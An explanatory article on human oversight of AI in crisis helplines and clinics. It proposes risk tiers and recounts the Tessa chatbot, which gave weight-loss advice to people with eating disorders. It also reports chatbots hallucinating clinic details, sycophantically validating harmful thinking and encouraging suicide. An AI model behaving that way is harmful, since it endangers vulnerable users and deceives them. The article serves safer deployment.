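# Human-in-the-loop AI in clinical and counselling services, and how risk tiers set the level of caution

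## What keeping a human in the loop means in a care service

In a helpline, therapy practice or clinic, human-in-the-loop AI is software that drafts, sorts or suggests under human review. A trained person approves or changes each output before it takes effect, and a person remains responsible for the care. A counsellor might request a draft reply to a distressed texter, rewrite half of it and send the result. A psychiatrist might correct an automatic summary of a session before filing it.

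How strict the human check is depends largely on what the software does. A tool that tidies up a counsellor's notes usually gets a light check, while a chatbot that talks to people in distress gets a heavy one, or the service refuses to run it. Some organisations formalise this by sorting AI uses into risk tiers, each with its own set of required safeguards.

### Why services want AI

Care services turn to AI mostly because more people ask for help than the staff can answer. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 crisis centres, received 33,279 texts in July 2022, the month the number went live, and 119,747 in September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Officials attribute part of the growth to advertising. Over those three years, the monthly average wait ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes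 for texts, and from 31 to 39 seconds for phone calls. Text conversations last longer than calls, so each counsellor becomes free less often, and some states don't staff their text lines around the clock.

Clinics have the same problem over a longer timescale. England's care regulator, CQC, surveyed 12,319 people who use community mental health services and found that 31% waited three months or more for an appointment (*Community mental health care is struggling to meet people’s needs*, 2026).

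Text services also attract AI because everything in them is already typed. Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, point out that the software gets the same words as the counsellor, who has no tone of voice or facial expression to go on either. The Social Science Research Council, a US research body, finds the motives for adoption understandable, since many helplines are short of money and staff, but complains that the marketing presents AI as a silver bullet. The complaint seems fair, because a long queue is evidence that a service needs more capacity but not that a given tool adds any.

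### Who sees the output

A tool is staff-facing if only counsellors, clinicians or managers see its output. It is user-facing if the person seeking help reads or hears the output directly. "User" here always means that person: the patient, client, caller or texter. (Software companies often use the word for whoever operates the program, which in a helpline would be the counsellor.)

The distinction between staff-facing and user-facing tools is slightly less clear for copilots, which suggest or draft replies for staff during a live conversation. A counsellor may well send a draft unchanged, and the user then reads text the AI wrote. The copilot still counts as staff-facing because the counsellor saw the draft first and chose to send it.

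### What the human does about it

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or change each AI output before it takes effect. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studies a clear example, an AI copilot on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. The counsellor decides when to request a draft, which appears in a separate panel. The counsellor can edit or discard the draft, and it reaches the user only if the counsellor sends it.

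With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while people monitor it, receive alerts and can step in. Helplines already supervise human volunteers in much the same way. At Crisis Text Line, a US text service, a supervisor has between three and 20 live conversations on screen and can join any of them when a volunteer needs support, according to Counseling Today's *crisis counseling via text* (2021).

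In practice, having a human in the loop differs from having a human on the loop in when the person can intervene. Flowable's *human in the loop vs human on the loop*, an explainer from a software vendor, describes the first as a process that stops and waits for a decision, and the second as one that continues under supervision. This matters for a helpline because a supervisor on the loop can cut a bad conversation short only after the user has read the message that raised the alarm.

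The remaining possibility is that no human is there. Steigerwald and colleagues describe apps such as Woebot, a therapy chatbot, that held whole conversations without a clinician watching in real time. There is also no clinician watching when someone turns to a general-purpose chatbot for comfort. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the British suicide-prevention charity, cites a survey in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

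People use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention, which could include a supervisor who only watches. It is therefore worth asking a supplier who promises a human in the loop whether the system holds its output until that human acts.

Experts disagree about whether a human must always be in the loop. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman says yes, because no evaluation of real outcomes has yet shown AI to be effective and safe in mental health care. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, also wants a human there for now, though he allows that the form of the loop can vary. He reports strong results from the trial, which weakens Kleinman's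 premise somewhat, but humans monitored the chatbot throughout, so the results don't show how it would do alone. The law professor Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on the people promoting an AI. If they can show that it does at least as well without a human, he wouldn't require one in its direct use. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron's answer is the closest to how risk tiers work. He would decide task by task, with little supervision for booking follow-up appointments and a lot for a definitive diagnosis.

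A person in the right position also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene, according to Duke Health AI Governance's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. A counsellor with three open chats may not have time to assess each output properly, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, adds to the problem.

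### The path of one message

When someone texts Crisis Text Line, the first two replies are automatic. They tell the texter that a counsellor is on the way and invite them to share a bit more, according to Crisis Text Line's *Reach a Crisis Counselor*. A language model could take over this greeting, and the texter would then read its words first.

Crisis Text Line (2020) described a machine-learning algorithm that ranks waiting texters, and said that those who indicate a high risk of suicide reach a counsellor within 25 seconds on average. AI has been part of this service for years, but it does not fit the definitions neatly. The tool is staff-facing because users never see the ranking. Yet the ranking can take effect without anyone approving it, and a user wrongly ranked low waits longer. Counseling Today reports that supervisors also triage incoming texts, which puts them on the loop rather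 than in it.

Then a trained volunteer picks up the conversation. Early on, the volunteer asks whether the texter has thought about suicide and, if so, whether they have a plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 to 48 hours. When all of these are present, the volunteer and texter work out a safety plan, which can be as simple as moving the means to another room. If that fails, a supervisor decides whether to call emergency services while the volunteer keeps texting. At this stage, AI could alert the supervisor to a worrying phrase, draft the volunteer's next message or replace the volunteer. Replacing the volunteer is very different from the other two uses, though a supplier may describe all three as "AI support".

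A model can draft the summary of a conversation afterwards. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) evaluates a staff-facing system for email counselling that goes further. One of its seven AI functions generates hypotheses about the interpersonal dynamics in a case, and the counsellor also gets a notepad and highlighter with no AI in them. A wrong detail in the notes may have no effect for weeks, until a different counsellor reads the file and believes it.

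The last stage is quality review, in which supervisors go back over finished conversations. Software can help score the conversations or pick out the ones worth reading. The Social Science Research Council counts quality assurance and simulated practice conversations for new counsellors among the unmistakable benefits of machine learning for helplines. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so reviewers have time to disagree with the software.

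### How a language model writes a reply

Most of the newer tools run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The model receives the conversation so far, plus the operator's instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. To set these probabilities, developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Some systems also search a database or generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they still produce the reply one token at a time.

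This procedure doesn't guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. If a user asks for a nearby walk-in clinic, the most likely continuation looks like a name, an address and a phone number, whether or not the clinic exists. Such invented facts are usually called hallucinations. A counsellor who knows the town may catch one, but the user probably won't, and may find out by calling a number that doesn't work.

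Models also tend to agree with the user too much, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training on ratings, since people often rate agreement highly. Samaritans warns that chatbots may reinforce harmful patterns of thinking and validate harmful behaviour. Sycophancy is especially troubling in counselling because it resembles good practice. Counsellors learn to validate feelings, and in writing, accepting that someone feels like a burden to their family looks very similar to agreeing that they are one.

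Models miss signs of danger. A plain statement of suicidal intent is much easier to spot than indirect signs, such as someone giving away their dog and thanking the counsellor for everything. Samaritans cites 2025 research in which common chatbots did better at low and high levels of suicide risk than at levels in between, and adds that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Developers have since replaced those models, so the exact pattern may not hold. The underlying difficulty is more likely to persist, because it probably comes partly from the messages themselves. Steigerwald and colleagues note that text also deprives human counsellors of non-verbal cues, and that people from different cultures may express distress through metaphor, indirection or silence. Crisis Text Line's volunteers therefore always ask directly about suicide.

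### An example helpline

A hypothetical text service with 10,000 conversations a month can help show how much work a safeguard takes and how much it catches. Each conversation contains 20 messages from the counsellor, so counsellors send 200,000 messages a month. In 3% of conversations, the user is at imminent risk of suicide. That is 300 conversations a month, or about ten a day. The 3% is a round assumption, not an estimate for any real helpline. The size of the service is realistic enough, since 988 received about twelve times as many texts in September 2025.

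Suppose an AI drafts all of those 200,000 messages and a counsellor spends ten seconds checking each one. The checking would take about 556 hours a month, or between three and four full-time jobs, though the counsellors would save some of the time they now spend writing. If the drafts instead go to users unchecked and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, users receive 200 such messages a month. If the errors are spread evenly, six of them occur in conversations with people at imminent risk. The number may well be higher, because those conversations are often the hardest to read and so probably have a higher error rate.

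### Caution rises as the output nears the user

How much harm the invented clinic address could do depends on where it appears. In a quality report it is a nuisance, and in a copilot's draft a counsellor can delete it before anyone relies on it. In a chatbot's message the user reads it at once, perhaps alone and in crisis, before any counsellor has checked it. Steigerwald and colleagues rank chatbots that counsel people directly as higher-stakes than training simulators or tools for counsellors. Services commonly follow the same order. They check note-taking and training tools lightly, look harder at drafts that a counsellor might send, and keep their heaviest safeguards, or an outright refusal, for AI that talks to people in distress.

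## Sorting each use of AI into a risk tier

To apply this order, a service has to decide which tier each use of AI belongs in. Perhaps the quickest way to start is with three questions from Tacklit, a company that sells software to mental health services. They ask whether the person seeking help interacts with the AI directly, whether humans supervise it, and how severe the person's condition is. Tacklit's co-founder Isar Mazer presented them at a panel of the International Association for Suicide Prevention, according to the company's *AI in Crisis Helplines* (2026).

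The questions are enough to sort the easy cases. A tool that writes monthly reports for managers is low-risk, and an unsupervised chatbot that talks to suicidal people is high-risk. The questions are less helpful for cases in between because Tacklit doesn't weight them. A supervised chatbot for people in crisis and an unsupervised one for people who sleep badly each raise two of the three concerns, and the scheme has no rule for ranking one above the other.

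Tacklit also recommends considering a tool's return alongside its risk, and finds some of the best near-term returns in saving staff time and reducing paperwork. As a vendor, Tacklit has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right. The return can help a service decide whether to adopt a tool, but it shouldn't affect the tool's risk tier, because a wrong message does the same harm however much time the tool saves.

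### One use at a time

Many products combine several uses. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a diagnostic system with two modes. Clinicians get a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each symptom and a level of confidence. Patients get feedback on a self-assessment without the diagnostic labels, and the program directs them to human help if they show signs of acute risk. The first step is to list the uses separately, because a single tier for the whole system would either burden clinicians with safeguards meant for patients or leave patients with too few.

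Steigerwald and colleagues divide AI in text counselling by the role it plays. Counsellor bots talk to users in place of a human, training simulators play a user so that trainees can practise, and counsellor-facing tools stay in the counsellor's workspace. This division shows that the risks differ in kind as well as in size. A simulator involves no real user, so the main worry is that practice won't carry over to real conversations. Supervisors judged one simulator, VirCo, 83% clinically plausible, but that figure is weak evidence of how its trainees later did with real people. With counsellor-facing tools, the worry is that a counsellor may absorb the software's biases while believing the judgement is their own.

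The division is too coarse for setting safeguards. The counsellor-facing group includes automatic documentation, risk alerts and draft replies, which can go wrong in very different ways. The bots include both Limbic Access, which handles self-referrals to Britain's National Health Service and sends clinicians a risk report, and chatbots that conduct whole courses of exercises. Steigerwald and colleagues also mention arrangements that fit none of the three groups, such as automatic translation that the user switches on without the counsellor knowing. A mistranslated remark about suicide could then mislead the counsellor badly.

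Other schemes sort by what the AI can do. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* compares AI in psychotherapy to cars, ranging from driver assistance to full self-driving. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, doubt that the comparison suits therapy and propose five levels instead. A level 1 system can answer exam questions, a level 3 system can follow a patient over several sessions under continuous oversight, and level 5, full mastery of therapy, is still hypothetical. These levels help a buyer judge a supplier's claims, but they aren't risk tiers. As Schuster and colleagues point out, developers can give a fairly simple system a lot of autonomy with patients. A crude chatbot that talks to users alone is probably more dangerous than a sophisticated one that drafts case summaries for a therapist.

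### The regulators' matrix

Medical device regulators have a more exact method. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, published a matrix in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) that rates software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the clinical decision. The categories run from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

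| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious when it progresses moderately, is often curable and doesn't normally need time-critical treatment. Non-serious conditions change slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. Time matters partly because it gives people a chance to notice the software's mistakes.

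The columns sort output by the action that follows from it. Output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, and IMDRF explicitly includes triage in this category. Output that only informs clinical management presents options or gathers information, without prompting action soon.

On this reading, software that ranks texters by suicide risk falls into category III, because it performs triage in a critical condition. A summary of someone's earlier contacts with the helpline would be category II, and a chatbot that gives therapy to suicidal people would be category IV. When a product covers several conditions, the most serious one determines the row. A helpline chatbot therefore doesn't belong in the bottom row, even if most texters are lonely rather than suicidal. In the example helpline, the 3%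 of conversations that involve imminent risk determine the row.

The definitions behind the matrix's headings take some account of who reads the output, though the headings themselves don't mention it. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without support from a professional. If a regulator regarded moderate depression as serious, a program that helps a psychologist choose the next exercise would be category II, and the same program used by a patient alone would be category III.

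This adjustment makes little difference for a suicide helpline, because the condition is already in the top row. Triage software is category III whether a counsellor or the caller reads the result. The matrix is therefore least able to distinguish staff-facing from user-facing AI in the services most concerned about the difference. It also covers only software that counts as a medical device, and it isn't a legal classification, which each country makes for itself.

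A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), fills part of the gap. It tells manufacturers to describe the intended user, from lay person to specialist physician, and how far the software acts alone. There are four degrees of autonomy:

- Autonomous output affects care without anyone intervening.
- Conditionally autonomous output does so only in some cases, as when software files normal results itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
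- Supervised output takes effect without approval while someone watches who can stop it. This is a human on the loop.
- Non-autonomous output is something a person considers before deciding, which is close to a human in the loop.

### Judging the task

Daniel Barron, the psychiatrist who would set oversight task by task, also proposes a method in his answer for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He would define the clinical task, describe the AI that would do it, and compare the result with how humans do the same job. He would happily let AI give standard advice on sleep, but would have a human double-check its screening for drug interactions. The comparison with humans is useful because a service can easily hold software to a standard that its own staff don't meet.

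*The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* calls a human in the loop a "non-negotiable default". This contradicts him less than it appears to, because the paper reserves clinical decisions for the clinician, and booking an appointment isn't one. WHO (2026) also sorts by task, in a short list entry that allows chatbots to offer mental health support but forbids AI diagnosis without human oversight. This does conflict with Tacklit's questions, because the permitted use is the one that faces the user.

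Sorting by task has a weakness, because a user who can type freely can change the task. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around this problem. A simulated client asks a coaching chatbot for help with anxiety, then gradually reveals that they are taking more of their prescribed medication than they should, so the task changes from coaching to a question about an overdose. The same could happen with a chatbot that only books appointments if a user replies that they won't be alive next week.

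A service should choose a user-facing tool's risk tier according to the riskiest conversation users are likely to have with it. Staff-facing tools are easier to keep to their task. A note-taking program will summarise a conversation about suicide in much the same way as one about exams, and the counsellor is still responsible for what happens next.

### Sort first, then add safeguards

Tacklit's second question, whether humans supervise the AI, makes the sorting circular. Suppose a service assigns its chatbot to a low tier because supervisors watch the conversations. The low tier requires little supervision, so the service cuts the supervisors' hours. The chatbot is now in the wrong tier, even though everyone followed the rules.

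IMDRF's 2025 supplement avoids this by telling manufacturers to categorise software before they apply any controls. It also notes that there is no agreed way to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting that probability to 1. A helpline can do the same without any statistics by assuming that the output is wrong and asking what would happen to the user.

It isn't always obvious whether a human reviewer is a safeguard added to a tool or part of the tool itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a physician rates each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Mo could presumably go on answering patients without the physicians, so they are a safeguard and shouldn't lower its tier. A copilot's drafts reach no one unless a counsellor sends them, so the counsellor's decision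 is part of the tool, and it makes sense to consider it when choosing the tier. IMDRF lists supervision among the features of a device and doesn't draw the line in quite this way, but some such rule is needed to keep copilots and chatbots out of the same tier.

### The tiers from lowest to highest

The table below is a synthesis of these schemes and not any organisation's official policy. Its five tiers differ in the kind of check they require:

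- Tier 1 needs spot checks.
- In tier 2, a staff member checks each output before relying on it.
- Tier 3 covers tools that affect live conversations or the queue, so someone on shift must be able to overrule them.
- Tier 4 requires software that detects danger and a human who can take over.
- In tier 5, the default is to refuse.

| Tier | Use | Who sees the output | Who can stop an error | Minimum safeguard |
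|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back-office reports, including call scoring at Lines for Life | Managers and supervisors | The manager, before acting on the report | Compare a sample with the original conversations |
| 1 | Training simulation, also at Lines for Life | Trainees and trainers | The trainer | A trainer tests each simulated caller and reviews the feedback |
| 2 | Notes | The counsellor, then colleagues | The counsellor who had the conversation | The counsellor corrects and approves the note before filing it |
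| 2 | Reference lookup | The counsellor | The counsellor, by opening the source | Every answer links to an entry in an approved directory |
| 3 | Reply drafts | The counsellor, then perhaps the user | The counsellor, before sending | Nothing goes out until the counsellor sends it, and the service records edits |
| 3 | Queue ordering | Staff at most | A supervisor who reads the waiting messages | A maximum wait for everyone, and a supervisor who can change the order |
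| 4 | Waiting-room chat | The user | The counsellor who takes over, usually after the user has read it | A narrow script, danger detection and a counsellor on shift |
| 4 | Between-session coaching | The user, and the therapist if they look | The therapist, usually after the user has read it | Danger detection that pauses the chat, shows crisis contacts and alerts the therapist |
| 5 | Unsupervised therapy | The user | Only the user | Refuse it, or run a trial in which clinicians monitor every reply |

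Some of these rankings are debatable. Waiting-room chat, in which software chats with a texter until a counsellor is free, reaches people when they are most distressed. It is ranked as lower risk than coaching here because the conversation is short and a human is due to join it. A helpline whose waits often exceed an hour should probably rank it as higher risk than coaching.

The coaching row is based on an AI coach that Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers clients between sessions. The company had recorded 352,649 conversations with the coach when Scult and colleagues, most of whom work there, described it. A second language model checks each message for signs of danger. If the concern is serious, the program pauses the conversation and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore the client's access. Therapists can also switch the coach off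 for one client or for all of them. The coach has instructions not to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis, which is part of the reason it ranks below therapy in risk.

A use can change tiers without any change to the software. A clinic might start by giving AI summaries only to therapists and later send them to patients too. IMDRF has manufacturers reconsider the category whenever a change to the product alters its stated purpose, and a service could likewise reconsider the tier whenever it changes who reads the output.

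### Where Lines for Life stands

Lines for Life, a crisis organisation in Oregon that answers 988 calls, has kept to uses near the top of this table, where the risks are lowest. Its Director of Clinical Personnel, Chris Nathe, spoke on the same panel as Mazer. Tacklit reports that the organisation uses AI to simulate callers when hiring, to train staff and to review the quality of conversations. Nathe also mentioned using AI to find trends in service data, but as a possibility, not a current use.

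Lines for Life's *The Human Touch* introduces one of the simulated callers, Finley, from Eastern Oregon, who might have suicidal thoughts after a disappointment at work. Role-play with a colleague can feel artificial, and it takes up the colleague's time. ReflexAI's *Transforming Crisis Line Training and Quality Assurance at Lines for Life*, a customer story from the supplier, reports that every trainee completes three simulations covering skills such as risk assessment and safety planning. These training simulations belong in tier 1. Hiring needs a little more care because a poor simulation could lead a service to reject a good candidate, so a person should make the decision and know how the score was produced.

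For quality review, supervisors used to examine about 3% of calls, and the software now analyses all of them for qualities such as empathy and the use of open-ended questions. At the example helpline, a random 3% sample would be 300 conversations a month, of which only about nine would involve imminent risk. Software that scores every conversation could direct supervisors to many more of these, but it would also produce 9,700 scores for conversations that no supervisor had read. Errors in tier 1 do harm slowly, though they can affect a whole workforce. For example, if the software consistently scored a warm but brief style as lacking empathy, counsellors might gradually learn to write longer messages for no good reason.

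ReflexAI adds that Lines for Life is extending the scoring to risk assessment. The scoring is still tier 1 if supervisors use it to coach staff. If a low score prompted someone to call a user back, the software would be influencing the user's care, and the scoring would belong in tier 3.

Lines for Life has also announced a limit on its use of AI. Its clinical chief, Greg Borders, says that AI "won't be client-facing", and its 2024 annual report uses the stronger word "never". This limit rules out tiers 4 and 5 completely, but it would still permit an AI that orders the queue. The accounts of how well Lines for Life's tools work come from the organisation and its supplier, so they are better evidence of which tools it uses than of how much those tools help.

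### A queue that no user sees

Queue ordering may be unsafe because someone at imminent risk may not be able to wait long. It still looks safe by the first of Tacklit's questions, because users never see the ranking.

Suppose ten people are waiting at the example helpline and a counsellor becomes free every two minutes. If counsellors take people in order of arrival, the third person waits six minutes. If the model wrongly ranks her last, she waits 20. If new texters also arrive every two minutes and the model ranks each of them above her, she never reaches a counsellor while that pace continues. She has no way of knowing that software caused the delay. Staff may not notice either, because they are busy with the people the model ranked first.

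This is why the minimum safeguard is a limit on how long anyone waits, which doesn't depend on the model being right about anyone. A rule that the model may only move people up the queue offers less protection than it seems to, because moving one person up moves others down. A supervisor who reads the waiting messages can catch some mistakes, but probably not all of them on a busy night.

There is also a strong case for ranking, as Barron's comparison with human practice shows. Seeing people in order of arrival takes no account of risk. If the tenth person is the one in danger, she waits 20 minutes under that system and two under an accurate model. But the tier doesn't depend on whether models detect danger accurately enough. Steigerwald and colleagues warn that when a bot triages people unsupervised and works less well for some groups, the failures can be fatal. That risk remains even if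 users never see the bot's output. Queue ordering therefore belongs in tier 3, well above the other staff-facing tools that users never see.

### A draft sent unchanged

A copilot counts as staff-facing even when the counsellor sends its draft unchanged. One could argue that a copilot used this way is really a chatbot, since the counsellor only presses send, and that it belongs in tier 4.

A counsellor who reads a draft and approves it unchanged is still a human in the loop, provided they would have stopped a bad draft. Good drafts don't need changes, and a rule that forced counsellors to edit every one would mostly produce pointless edits.

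If AI drafts every message at the example helpline, counsellors face 200 seriously wrong drafts a month. With the same software and written policy, the number that reaches users depends on the counsellors' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they correct or reject. At a catch rate of 90%, users receive 20 of the wrong drafts, and at 50% they receive 100. If counsellors approve everything without reading it, users receive all 200, as they would from a chatbot.

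A service can therefore start a copilot in tier 3, but it needs evidence to keep it there. The time between a draft appearing and the counsellor sending it is more informative than the share of drafts sent unchanged, which is a poor measure by itself because it rises both when the drafts improve and when counsellors stop paying attention. Nobody can read four sentences and compare them with a difficult conversation in one second. If counsellors send most drafts that quickly, the copilot needs tier 4 safeguards until the service fixes the problem.

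## The reasons organisations give for treating staff-facing and user-facing AI differently

Giving a copilot tier 4 safeguards once counsellors stop reading its drafts assumes that an AI's mistakes are more dangerous in front of a user than in front of a counsellor. Organisations in the field give five main reasons for thinking so:

- A trained person can stop an error. eMHIC's *Empowering Care*, an article by the makers of the helpline software Aselo, gives the example of Børns Vilkår, Denmark's national youth helpline. Its AI assistant follows a conversation and recommends reference material, which the counsellor can use or ignore.
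- A user in crisis is less able to discount bad advice. Child Helpline International, a network of more than 150 child helplines, argued in July 2026 that safety shouldn't depend on how well a child understands AI.
- The harm may be irreversible. Samaritans warned in its February 2026 briefing that chatbots have exposed people to information about suicide methods and, in some cases, encouraged suicide.
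- Someone must be accountable. Samaritans also objects that chatbots can create an illusion of empathy with no real understanding or accountability behind it.
- Users came for a human. Child Helpline International's *Supporting children and young people in an AI-enabled world* describes helplines as places where a child can speak to a human being who listens without judgement.

Samaritans and Child Helpline International were writing about chatbots that the public uses, not tools for staff. They therefore argue against user-facing AI in a crisis, and only indirectly support the claim that staff-facing AI is safer. eMHIC makes both arguments, but people who develop software for counsellors wrote its article, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

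### Who can stop an error

Counsellors can easily check the recommendations of Børns Vilkår's assistant. If it recommends the wrong article, the counsellor can see that the article is about something else and ignore it. A draft reply is harder to judge because a bad one can read as smoothly as a good one, and reviewers do miss errors. The argument from human review is therefore stronger for some staff-facing tools than for others.

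eMHIC also accepts one kind of user-facing AI. Aselo includes a chatbot that asks people survey questions before they reach a counsellor. It can send only a fixed set of messages, and it passes anyone who has trouble with it to a human. Nobody approves each message as it goes out, but someone can read the whole set beforehand. A fixed script thus gives users some of the protection that a counsellor would. The protection lasts only as long as the script stays fixed, which turned out to matter a great deal for an American eating disorders charity in 2023.

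### The Tessa chatbot

Researchers at several universities built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). They wrote a decision tree of answers to questions about body image, weight and food, so Tessa could send only replies that a person had written. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the researchers tested it in a clinical trial and considered it effective after checking in with participants six months later. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not for people who seemed to have one already. A San Francisco company called Cass ran the software free of charge.

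Later that year, Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused. In a statement to Cheddar News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

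NEDA had already received a warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the wording soon disappeared, but that nobody would admit to writing it. Rauws said it came from the pre-written script, and the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a complaint early in 2023 about the generative feature, which Thompson said she didn't recognise. If Rauws was right about the source of the snack advice, even a fixed script can contain bad advice when nobody is sure what is in it.

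Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its helpline. Six paid staff and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year, according to Fortune (2023). The staff had recently decided to unionise. According to The Conversation, NEDA denied that this was connected to the closure, and its vice president cited rising demand, long waits and the legal liability of using volunteers. In an email to volunteers that March, Thompson described a change to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". She later said that people had conflated two separate decisions and that Tessa was never a substitute for the helpline.

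News of the closure led many people to try the chatbot over the Memorial Day weekend, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and when she asked for more details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and keep to a daily calorie limit. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried it and got the same weight-loss target. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

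eMHIC writes that Tessa's builders put its failure rate at 0.1%. The figure seems to have come from Thompson, who told VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) that "off messaging" made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25 of them. She added that traffic had risen by 600% and that some people had been trying to trick the chatbot.

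This failure rate is a rough figure at best. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes the 25,000 messages as exchanged with Tessa, so they presumably include what users typed. If users wrote half of them, the failure rate per reply was nearer 0.2%. NEDA could also count only the failures it knew about. Thompson told VentureBeat that NEDA had seen nothing like this among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa, although Ostroff had complained seven months earlier. On the other hand, testers who kept asking about weight loss may have provoked more failures than ordinary visitors would.

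Tessa's 0.1% matches the error rate assumed for the example helpline, which would send 200 bad messages a month if nobody reviewed them, or 400 if the rate were 0.2%. If errors fell at random, about one conversation in 50 would contain at least one at the 0.1% rate. Errors probably wouldn't fall at random, because Maxwell and Conason got matching advice from the same software on the same subject. A chatbot that handles one topic badly may fail most people who raise it, and for Tessa that topic was weight, which many of its users were worried about.

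A trained volunteer would probably have recognised the advice as dangerous, as Maxwell did at once. Human review need not have been expensive. Tessa had 5,289 users over about 15 months, or roughly 12 a day, so one person could have read every conversation the next morning. This would have been too late for users who had already read a bad message, but it might have revealed months earlier that Tessa was composing its own answers.

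### Advice that is dangerous to some readers

Tessa's weight-loss advice was dangerous because of who was asking. Maxwell herself said it might sound benign to most people. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the generative feature drew only on authoritative sources and that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider about losing weight. That recommendation protects readers who will weigh the advice and check it before acting. But someone with an eating disorder may already want to eat less, and the weight-loss advice seemed to come from an eating disorders charity.

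Samaritans makes a similar point about suicide, warning that chatbots may encourage people to act on harmful impulses. Child Helpline International is also concerned about attachment, and tells counsellors to look out for children who talk to a chatbot for hours or call it the only one who understands them. A child who believes that will find it hard to doubt what the chatbot says.

It is plausible that people in a crisis are less able to reject bad advice, but this is based more on clinical experience than on measurement. Samaritans cites no experiment comparing how well people do this in and out of a crisis. Counsellors can be poor judges too, especially at the end of a night shift, but they have training, a supervisor to ask and some distance from the problem.

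The possibility of irreversible harm makes even a low error rate hard to accept. Some of the example helpline's 200 bad messages would reach people at imminent risk, who may die before the helpline can correct the mistake. eMHIC accordingly tells helplines to take unlikely risks seriously when the impact would be significant. But staff-facing AI can also lead to irreversible harm. A suicidal texter may die if the AI ranks them at the back of the queue, just as they may if nobody is available to reply.

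### Who answers for the harm

Everyone involved in Tessa could hold someone else responsible. The researchers had built a closed system, Cass said it had followed its contract, and NEDA said it hadn't known about the new feature. NEDA and Cass both apologised but never agreed on who should have checked the feature.

With a counsellor in the loop, it is clear who sent a message, but not whether that person deserves the blame for it. If a helpline gives a counsellor three live chats and a few seconds to check each draft, the managers who set that workload are at least as responsible for a bad message as she is. A human check could make accountability worse if it lets a service blame its most junior staff for a supplier's mistakes.

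Accountability also doesn't strictly require a person to read each message. In its background to the question of whether a human must always be in the loop, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that if a chatbot counted as therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe it, monitor whether it worked and deal with any harm. Without a clinician, the chatbot would be more like a medicine sold over the counter, and regulators would check the claims made for it. A person or company could therefore be accountable for a user-facing AI, provided they had accepted the responsibility beforehand. A helpline probably needs, at minimum, a contract that forbids the supplier from changing how replies are produced without written approval.

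Child Helpline International proposes something similar for harm from outside chatbots. It wants each helpline to name one person to handle AI-related queries, and to have set procedures for reporting harmful outputs and finding out about redress. Helplines could use the same arrangement for their own tools.

### People who wanted a human

The other four reasons mostly concern what happens when AI makes mistakes or causes harm, but some users would want a human even if the AI made no mistakes. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* says that a trained listener can hear the crack in a caller's voice and AI can't. On a text line, the listener can't hear it either. Samaritans' chief executive, Julie Bentley, says that AI is no replacement for human connection, especially for people who feel suicidal.

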